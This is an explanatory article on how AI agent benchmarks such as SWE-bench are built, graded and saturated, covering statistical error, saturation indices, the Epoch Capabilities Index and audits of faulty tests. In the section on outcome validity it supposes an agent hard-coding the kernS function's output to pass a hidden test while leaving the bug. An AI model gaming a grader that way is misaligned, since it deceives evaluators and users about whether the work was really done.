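# Benchmark saturation and the evaluation of AI agents on long tasks

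## How an agent benchmark turns a run into a score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI systems that can act, such as repairing a program, booking a flight, or changing a setting on a desktop computer. Each task comes with a way to decide whether the system completed it, and the headline result is usually the percentage of tasks completed. Researchers had long compared language models on exam-style questions. Task-based benchmarks became common from about 2023, as developers began connecting models to tools and letting them work through many steps on their own.

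These benchmarks have not stayed useful for long. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of 2,294 software repair tasks, and the best model tested, Claude 2, completed 1.96% of them. By February 2026 the top score on a cleaned-up subset of those tasks was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so that their scores no longer distinguish them. The usual response is to build harder tasks and, lately, longer ones that take a skilled person hours or days. The percentage is calculated at the end of a fairly long procedure, and most problems with it arise in the earlier steps.

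### The parts of a run

A language model on its own takes in text (and often images) and produces text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the actions specified in its output, returns the results, and manages its memory. SWE-agent, a well-known scaffold for programming tasks, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks the code for errors, and a tool for searching a directory (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

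The agent is the model together with its scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" more narrowly, for the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. The wider sense matches what gets a score, and Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also uses it. The distinction matters because the scaffold can greatly change a model's score, from 2.7% to 28.3% for GPT-4 on the same 300 tasks in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

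The agent works in an environment, such as a container (a sealed-off software installation), a virtual machine or a set of websites. It acts, reads the result, and repeats this until it declares itself finished or exhausts its budget, which is the evaluator's limit on steps, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time or money for the task.

A run leaves a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and an outcome, which is the state in which the agent left the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The grader, which decides whether the work counts, normally checks the outcome. It may be a program, such as a suite of software tests or a script that inspects files and settings, a second language model with a marking scheme,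 or a person. Programs are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Models and people handle open-ended work better, but models are less consistent and people are slower and more expensive.

The pass rate is the share of tasks whose result the grader accepts.

### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug opens an issue describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.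 They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The reference solution for each task is the human programmer's original fix, which SWE-bench users call the gold patch.

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to have software developers check the tasks, and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. One of these, for example, involves SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `kernS` turns a string of text into a formula. A user reported that `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error message about the program trying to read a variable named `kern` before giving it a value.

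The agent receives the text of this issue and the full SymPy codebase as it was just before the fix. Across the benchmark, the issue text averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the code to change. In this case, the user's snippet shows which module contains `kernS`. A competent agent might open that file, run the snippet to reproduce the crash, find the path through the function that never assigns `kern`, make an edit, run the snippet again and stop. It then submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and add.

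Patches can be very small. In another task from the set, Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. The gold patch replaces a `$` with a `\Z` in two lines of code. Gold patches add or remove about 33 lines on average, though the typical one is closer to 15.

Grading happens on a fresh copy of the code, in roughly this order:

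1. The grading software resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs it with the right versions of Python and other packages.
2. It adds the tests from the human programmer's pull request. The agent has not seen them.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch is malformed, the software attempts an automatic repair and tries once more, and a second failure scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and compares each result with a stored list of what should pass.

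That list has two parts. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. For `kernS`, the pull request added one line asserting that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed before the fix and must still pass after it, so an agent cannot repair one function by breaking another. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests come from the test files that the pull request changed, which are often a small part of the project's full suite.

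The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test that produces no result counts as failed. A nearly correct solution gets no credit. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, in which a heading was formatted wrongly when a particular setting was on. Their own fine-tuned model, SWE-Llama, found the right function among more than 1,500 lines of input and edited it, but its version behaved as though the setting were always on. A test that built the documentation with the setting off failed, so the attempt scored zero.

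### How this differs from an exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a very hard test of the older, question-and-answer kind. It has 2,500 questions at the edge of academic knowledge. In one, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small paired bone that hummingbirds have but other birds in their order lack. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer. The model writes out some reasoning and then a final answer. A second model compares only the final answer with the key, allowing for differences of form such as a decimal in place of a fraction, so a correct answer counts even if the reasoning is nonsense. The model being tested has no environment to change and no intermediate results to react to.

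Giving the model a search engine and a way to run code turns the exam into an agent benchmark. The questions and the answer key stay the same, but the model now answers each question after a run, in which it looks things up, calculates, reads the results and tries again. The score therefore also depends on how good the search tool is, how many searches the budget allows, and what the agent can reach online. Phan and colleagues required questions that a quick internet search would not answer, but they also published the exam's 2,500 questions (keeping a separate private set), so an agent with open web access could come across the answers.

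A benchmark used to test agents can also be run without one. In the original 2023 experiments on SWE-bench, no model acted as an agent. A keyword search selected files from the repository, and the model wrote its patch in one go from those files. Even when allowed to fill 27,000 tokens, the search in almost half of the cases missed every file that the human fix had changed. Claude 2's score of 1.96% comes from this combination of keyword search and a single patch. So "agentic" describes how an evaluator runs a test at least as much as it describes the tasks, and two scores on one benchmark can come from quite different procedures.

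### The error on a pass rate

A pass rate comes from a limited number of tasks, so it carries some sampling error. Suppose that the *n* tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and that the agent passes a share *s* of them. Each task contributes a 1 or a 0, and the variance of such a result is *s*(1 − *s*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the share the agent would achieve on the whole pool, is the square root of that:

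standard error = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

An agent that passes 80% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. The error is largest at a pass rate of 50% and shrinks toward 0% or 100%. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, so scores on small subsets are much less precise. SWE-bench Verified contains only 45 tasks that the annotators expected to take a developer more than an hour, and an agent that passes half of those has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

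The formula probably understates the uncertainty about programming in general, because it treats the tasks as independent random draws. They come from only 12 projects, and bugs within one project resemble each other. For a reader who cares only about these 500 tasks, the formula overstates the uncertainty, because the only remaining error is the variation between runs. An agent that always passes the same 400 tasks and always fails the other 100 would score exactly 80% every time. Some results also cover fewer than 500 tasks. The research group Epoch AI reports *SWE-bench Verified* results on 484, the ones it could validate on its own machines. The US standards agency NIST has applied a more elaborate statistical method, the generalised linear mixed model, to results from 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measures uncertainty more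 precisely than current techniques do. The simple formula is still a useful first check on any claimed lead of a point or two.

### Two conditions for a meaningful score

Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem to two conditions and bases a checklist for benchmark builders on them. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader returns a positive result if and only if the agent did the task. A score can therefore mislead if an agent solves a task without the ability, fails a task despite having it, or is wrongly passed or failed by the grader.

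The `kernS` task shows how outcome validity can fail. An agent could make the function return `2*x/(x-1)` whenever it receives exactly the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test would pass, but the bug would remain for other inputs. This is a false positive, in which the grader accepts bad work. Anthropic reports an example of a false negative, in which good work is rejected. In a simulated flight booking, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed the task as written. Audits have found many errors of both kinds in SWE-bench.

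Task validity fails when an agent can succeed without the skill being tested, or can fail despite having it. A model whose training data included the fix for `kernS` may reproduce it without diagnosing anything. Improving the grader would not help, because the patch would be correct. As an example of the second kind of failure, Zhu and colleagues cite WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, where limits on how often an agent could query the sites stopped agents from finishing.

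The two conditions are not always easy to separate. OpenAI found a SWE-bench task whose hidden test requires a warning with exact wording that the issue never mentions. The fault could be in the grader, which rejects sound repairs, or in the task description, which omits a requirement. Either way, failing the task doesn't show that the agent cannot program.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers of AI products probably use agent benchmarks most. When a stronger model comes out, a team with its own set of tests can find out where it is better and switch within days, whereas Anthropic estimates that a team without one faces weeks of testing. Public benchmarks are less precise for this purpose. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), describes developers who change a scaffold, see the overall score move by a few points, and don't know why.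 On a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, a change of that size may be due to chance alone.

Scores also reach people outside engineering teams. SWE-bench Verified results became a standard part of new model announcements, and NIST lists procurers among the people who need to understand such results. A buyer's main worry is a score that is too high, because the buyer then pays for ability the agent lacks.

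A score that understates a model's ability is a problem when a company uses the benchmark to assess risk. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench as one of several measures in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks catastrophic risks from its models. The ability to complete software tasks unaided counted toward a "Medium" level of risk from autonomy, so a faulty test that rejects good patches makes a model look safer than it is. The Verified subset was created largely because OpenAI had concluded that the original tasks understated what models could do.

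Forecasters use the same scores to track progress over time. When Phan and colleagues published their exam, the best model they tested scored 13.4%, and they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. A constant grading error does limited harm to a trend because it affects early and late scores alike, but an error that grows over time distorts the trend more. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in 2026 partly because it judged that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark the models had seen in training.

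## How a benchmark stops separating the best models

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from genetics to international law, is a typical saturated benchmark. When it came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, and random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates that a model could score at most about 93% without cheating. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

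### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling, the highest score that models can actually reach. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated.

The difference matters because stagnation can end. Top models may all score around 40% because they lack the same skill, because the results are noisy, or because a flaw in the benchmark affects them all in the same way. A new kind of model may then score well above the rest, which makes the benchmark useful again. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) had already distinguished a true ceiling from two other causes of flat scores, a lack of technical progress and a lack of interest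 among researchers, though all three can look the same from the scores alone.

Reaching human level is different from both saturation and stagnation. Suppose that skilled people complete 72% of a benchmark's tasks and the five best agents complete 74%, 79%, 84%, 88% and 91%. All five agents have passed human level, but the benchmark still ranks them. Akhtar and colleagues also have a practical reason to avoid human baselines, since many benchmarks have none and the rest measure them inconsistently.

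### Why easy tasks carry little information

The loss of discriminative power begins with single tasks. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that began in educational testing, describes the chance *p* that a test-taker succeeds at a task with an S-shaped logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

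What one attempt reveals about ability depends on two things. One is how much *p* moves when ability rises slightly, which is the slope of the curve, *a* × *p*(1 − *p*). The other is the randomness of a single pass or fail, whose variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians divide the square of the slope by the variance, and call the result the information in the task:

information = [*a* × *p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*)

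The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the chance of success is 50%. At 94% it is about 0.056, so an evaluator needs more than four times as many tasks to measure ability as well as at 50%. At 99% it is about 0.01, and the evaluator needs about 25 times as many.

If all the tasks are alike, a gain in ability that raises one agent's score from 50% to 61% would raise a stronger agent's score only from 91% to 94%. On 500 tasks, the first gap is about 3.5 standard errors and the second is about 1.8. A three-point lead near the top can therefore reflect a substantial improvement, but it is much harder to distinguish from chance.

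Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which reduces the information further. An agent can score 94% on 500 tasks by having a 94% chance of passing each one, or by always passing 440 and having an even chance on the other 60. In the second case, the 440 easy tasks contribute no information, and the total is only about half as large (15 units against 28, if *a* is 1). A benchmark can also stagnate in the middle of its range. For example, an agent that always passes 250 tasks and always fails the other 250 scores 50%, and a slightly better agent would probably score 50% too.

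Adding more tasks of the same kind helps separate the best agents only if those agents sometimes pass the tasks and sometimes fail them. When a benchmark has few hard tasks, the result may also be a wide error bar instead of a cluster of scores. For example, the evaluator METR's estimate of the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could finish ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

### The saturation index, step by step

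Akhtar and colleagues turn the bunching of top scores into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the scores of the five best models, from the highest, *s*₁, to the fifth, *s*₅.
2. Replace the number of tasks, *n*, with a smaller "effective" number, which by default is √*n*.
3. Compute the standard error of the difference between first and fifth place: SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / effective number ).
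4. Divide the gap by that error to get the normalised range: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
5. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²).

If the five scores are identical, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls quickly toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low when the index is from 0.01 up to 0.3, high from 0.7 up to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or more.

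On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the best model might score 94% and the fifth-best 91%. The two variances are 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564 and 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819, which add up to 0.1383. The effective number of tasks is √500, or about 22.4. The standard error is √(0.1383 / 22.4), about 7.9 percentage points, and *R* is 3 / 7.9, about 0.38. The index is 0.86, which is high saturation.

With the full 500 tasks in step 3, the standard error shrinks to 1.66 points, *R* rises to 1.80 and the index drops to 0.04, which is low saturation, even though the models and tasks are the same. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to keep benchmark size from dominating the result, because benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. This is a practical choice that doesn't follow from sampling theory.

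The same recalculation produces similar changes on real benchmarks. The table's default values come from Akhtar and colleagues, and the last column shows the results of their formula with the full number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between 1st and 5th | Index, default | Index, full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
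| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Across all 60 benchmarks in the study, the default and full-*n* rankings have a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep the same label. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how tightly scores are bunched on two benchmarks, but weak as a yes-or-no test of saturation.

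The full-*n* version isn't clearly correct either. Under the 95% significance test in the same study, two models count as statistically similar when *R* is 1.96 or less, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. The example's index of 0.04 is therefore labeled "low saturation" even though the test detects no difference between the models. Comparing first place with fifth also introduces a selection effect. If five equally good agents each had a true pass rate of 92.5%, and their errors were independent, luck alone would put the best about 2.7 points above the worst on 500 tasks, close to the example's three-point spread.

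The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always counted as having reached it. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation, but a reader can't tell that from the index alone.

### Comparing agents task by task

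The two models attempt the same tasks, and they will tend to pass the same easy ones and fail the same hard or broken ones. These shared results cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the correct variance of the difference subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' results. The study's formula for the standard error in step 3 omits this term, which treats the models as though they had taken different tests.

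A paired comparison looks only at the tasks on which the two agents disagree. If agent A alone passes *b* tasks and agent B alone passes *c*, then

SE of the difference = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

In the example, A passes 470 tasks and B passes 455. Suppose A alone passes 20 and B alone passes 5. The standard error is then about 1.0 point, so the three-point lead is three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better on tasks of this kind. Under the unpaired formula, the same lead is only 1.8 standard errors, because using that formula amounts to assuming that the agents disagree on about 70 tasks. If they did disagree on that many, pairing would not reduce the standard error.

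A benchmark may look saturated on a leaderboard while the task-by-task results still separate the leading agents. Akhtar and colleagues had to work from leaderboard scores, which don't include the task-by-task results needed for a paired comparison.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited benchmark papers. They dropped benchmarks with unclear scoring, little use or poor leaderboard data, and added some to fill gaps. Of the final 60, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more.

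The team then tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last. When they fitted all the factors together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but that trend on its own is not statistically significant. The result for size comes partly from how the index is calculated. If the example above had 5,000 tasks instead of 500 and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.86 to 0.63. Larger test sets do separate models better, but the study can't show how much of the association between size and saturation goes beyond the effect of this calculation.

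Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant after adjusting for age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, though they were also 16 months younger on average.

Akhtar and colleagues detected no effect on saturation from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to support their conclusion that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Privacy may also be worth having because it limits contamination, the exposure of models to the test's answers.

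The finding on answer format rests on more evidence. The study compared 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, to 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age and found no meaningful difference between the two groups.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. This fits the argument about information, since experts can write questions that the best models still sometimes fail. But crowdsourced benchmarks were older as a group, so age may explain part of the gap.

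All these results are correlations. An old benchmark may saturate because developers have tuned their models to it, its answers have leaked, or models have simply improved since it was written. The study covers only text-based benchmarks, which excludes tests where an agent works from images of a computer screen. Its scores are also snapshots from leaderboards that may be incomplete or out of date. It lists ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzles, among the benchmarks that had not saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of those puzzles.

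### When saturation is good news

Saturation can mean that models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues treat it as neutral and say that it becomes a problem when the scores do not reflect mastery. If the tasks are valid and cover the job well, any agent that scores near the ceiling will do, and a buyer can choose among them on price or speed.

Small differences between the best models can still matter to users. An agent that passes 97% of tasks fails half as often as one that passes 94%, and someone who runs thousands of tasks a week will notice the difference.

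A score near the ceiling on a test of dangerous abilities isn't enough for a developer to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A perfect score shows that the model has at least the abilities the benchmark covers, but the developer also needs an upper limit on what else the model can do.

### Reading how a model solved an easy task

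Two agents may pass the same task even if one goes straight to the fault and the other makes a dozen failed edits first. A pass-or-fail score doesn't record that difference, and some researchers blame this for much of saturation. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups tested whether the transcripts of solved tasks still show which models are more capable.

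One study recreated saturation from past results. For each half-year, it took the three strongest models from the previous half-year and set aside every task that all three had solved. These easy tasks represented a saturated benchmark, and the remaining tasks measured how capable the newer models were. The study gave the prediction methods only transcripts of easy tasks that a newer model had solved, so they could not infer its capability from its pass rate.

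The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, it cut the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a baseline that used only scores. Simple features such as transcript length did not do significantly better than the baseline. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it in effect assumes no progress, giving every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models.

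The method is not yet dependable. In tests on earlier periods in mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four out of ten cases. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked in a new way, and evaluators most need the method for such new kinds of models. Hiding the models' reasoning also made the error three to four times as large in programming, cybersecurity and science, and developers of closed models often hide it.

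### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The more common response is to combine benchmarks, so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number based on its scores on many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the paper.

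The index applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A statistical fit estimates all three for every model and benchmark at once, using only the scores. Release dates and computing power play no part.

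Models from different years can be compared because some models have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks. Suppose an old model was tested only on an exam that has since saturated, and a new model only on that exam's harder successor. No benchmark compares the two directly. But if a third model scored 85% on the old exam and 30% on the new one, its results show how much harder the new exam is, and the fit can then place all three models on one scale. With hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks, there are many such links.

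The slope determines how soon a benchmark saturates. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models at 145 and 150, whose expected scores are 48% and 72% on ARC-AGI and 49% and 59% on WeirdML. At 160 and 165, WeirdML separates models better, because the formula predicts 76% and 83% on WeirdML and 96% and 98% on ARC-AGI.

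The ECI scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability.

In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on the index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. The top score was 173 in the snapshot accompanying Epoch AI's profile of an older model, *Claude Opus 4.5*. Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models when it was released in November 2025, but in the snapshot its score of 152 placed it 65th of 248. A single benchmark that separates models well at 152 would probably do little to separate those at 173, whereas the index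 can rank both groups.

### Where the common scale falls short

The index does not fully separate the leading models. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval that begins at 159.3. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so an interval six points wide covers about five months of progress. A one-point lead therefore means very little, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, since part of the uncertainty may be common to both.

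Scores can also move without any change in the model. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so earlier values may shift slightly. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while the October newsletter gives it 166.

Jaeho Lee's comparison also shows that an overall score can hide differences in specific skills. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering benchmarks, by 164 to 167. The software engineering scores are more relevant to a company that wants a programming agent. A single scale summarises models well only as long as their abilities rise together, which may be happening less than before. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models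 from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onward. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is suggestive at best.

The ECI also depends on people building harder benchmarks as the existing ones saturate. If a model scores close to 100% on every benchmark, the fit shows that its capability is high but not how high. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, falls in this range, as do its scores on ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench.

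The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate the index, and that they may report only their best results. To counter selective reporting, it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Faulty questions can also make a very strong model look weaker than it is, because the curve rises toward 100% while scores on a benchmark like MMLU stop near 93%.

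A high ECI does not guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

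## What the SWE-bench tests measure and where they misjudge

In 2026 OpenAI audited two versions of SWE-bench and found that both contained many tests that reject correct fixes, which makes models look weaker than they are. Other tests are too easy to pass. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed. These errors push a score in opposite directions, and the size of either one can't be determined from the score alone.

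### Three versions in two years

The original SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, and some of its tasks were hard because they were flawed. OpenAI lists three kinds of flaw: tests that were too specific, issue texts that could be read several ways when the tests accepted only one, and tests that could fail because of the operating system or Python version. To remove such tasks, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, with three developers judging each one independently. They discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks they reviewed, and the remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

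Scores on Verified rose quickly. GPT-4o completed 23% of the tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Progress then slowed, and in the six months before February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

By then, Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, had released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It came out in September 2025 with 1,865 tasks, which the software company Tessl describes as divided into public, held-out and commercial sets. Most published scores use only the 731 public tasks. These cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, whereas the two earlier versions used only Python. When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended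 Pro instead.

### What Verified asks an agent to do

Most tasks in Verified are small. The developers who reviewed them estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain report that 39% of the tasks fell under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. The developers expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Fixes with longer estimates also changed more lines of code. The human fixes averaged 5 changed lines in the quickest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the group from one to four hours.

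The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix six of the tasks, including four from the group estimated to be quickest. Those four took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and Brand and Denain point out that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects. An engineer new to a codebase would need longer than the estimates assume.

The tasks are also similar to one another. Amazon classed 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and the five largest projects account for more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

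Much of this follows from how the builders selected tasks. They chose pull requests that resolve a reported issue and also change the tests, which are usually small, self-contained repairs. The human review then removed vague issues, although working out what a vague request means is a large part of a programmer's job. Each filter made grading more reliable but the tasks less typical of software work.

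Some issue texts suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues called this a "solution leak" and argued that it makes the benchmark unrealistic and too easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often contain suggested fixes and many projects ask for them. They are right about realism, but passing such a task is still weak evidence that the agent can diagnose a fault by itself.

Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. This conclusion depends on the tests correctly identifying which fixes work.

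### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI began its audit of Verified by running its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selecting the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem that a reviewer flagged.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required an implementation detail that a correct repair does not need. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for features that the task description did not mention. The remaining seven faulty tasks had other faults.

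A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse, Pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, ignored type hints, which state what type of value a variable should hold. For the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, though the issue doesn't mention it. An agent could read the type hints correctly with a function of another name and still fail, because Python would stop with an import error before running any test in the file.

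The tests for the SymPy function `nthroot_mod`, for example, are too wide. The function solves *x*ⁿ = *a* mod *p*, which means it finds a number *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the root zero when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0, since 0⁵ is 0 and 17 × 17 is divisible by 17. This is simple to fix, but the human programmer's pull request dealt with three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The task description contains only the issue about the missing root, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue described and then failed the tests for the other two.

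An agent is more likely to pass tests with the second kind of fault, because while working carefully on `nthroot_mod` it might notice the function's other limitations and fix them unasked. Careful work on type hints would not lead it to the name `get_annotation`, although OpenAI accepts that some models might come up with it.

The 59.4% share applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. They took the five best entries on the public leaderboard, found 85 tasks that none of them had solved, and examined 40, judging 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85 unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Applying the rate to tasks that only one or two entries had solved as well raises the estimate to 10%.

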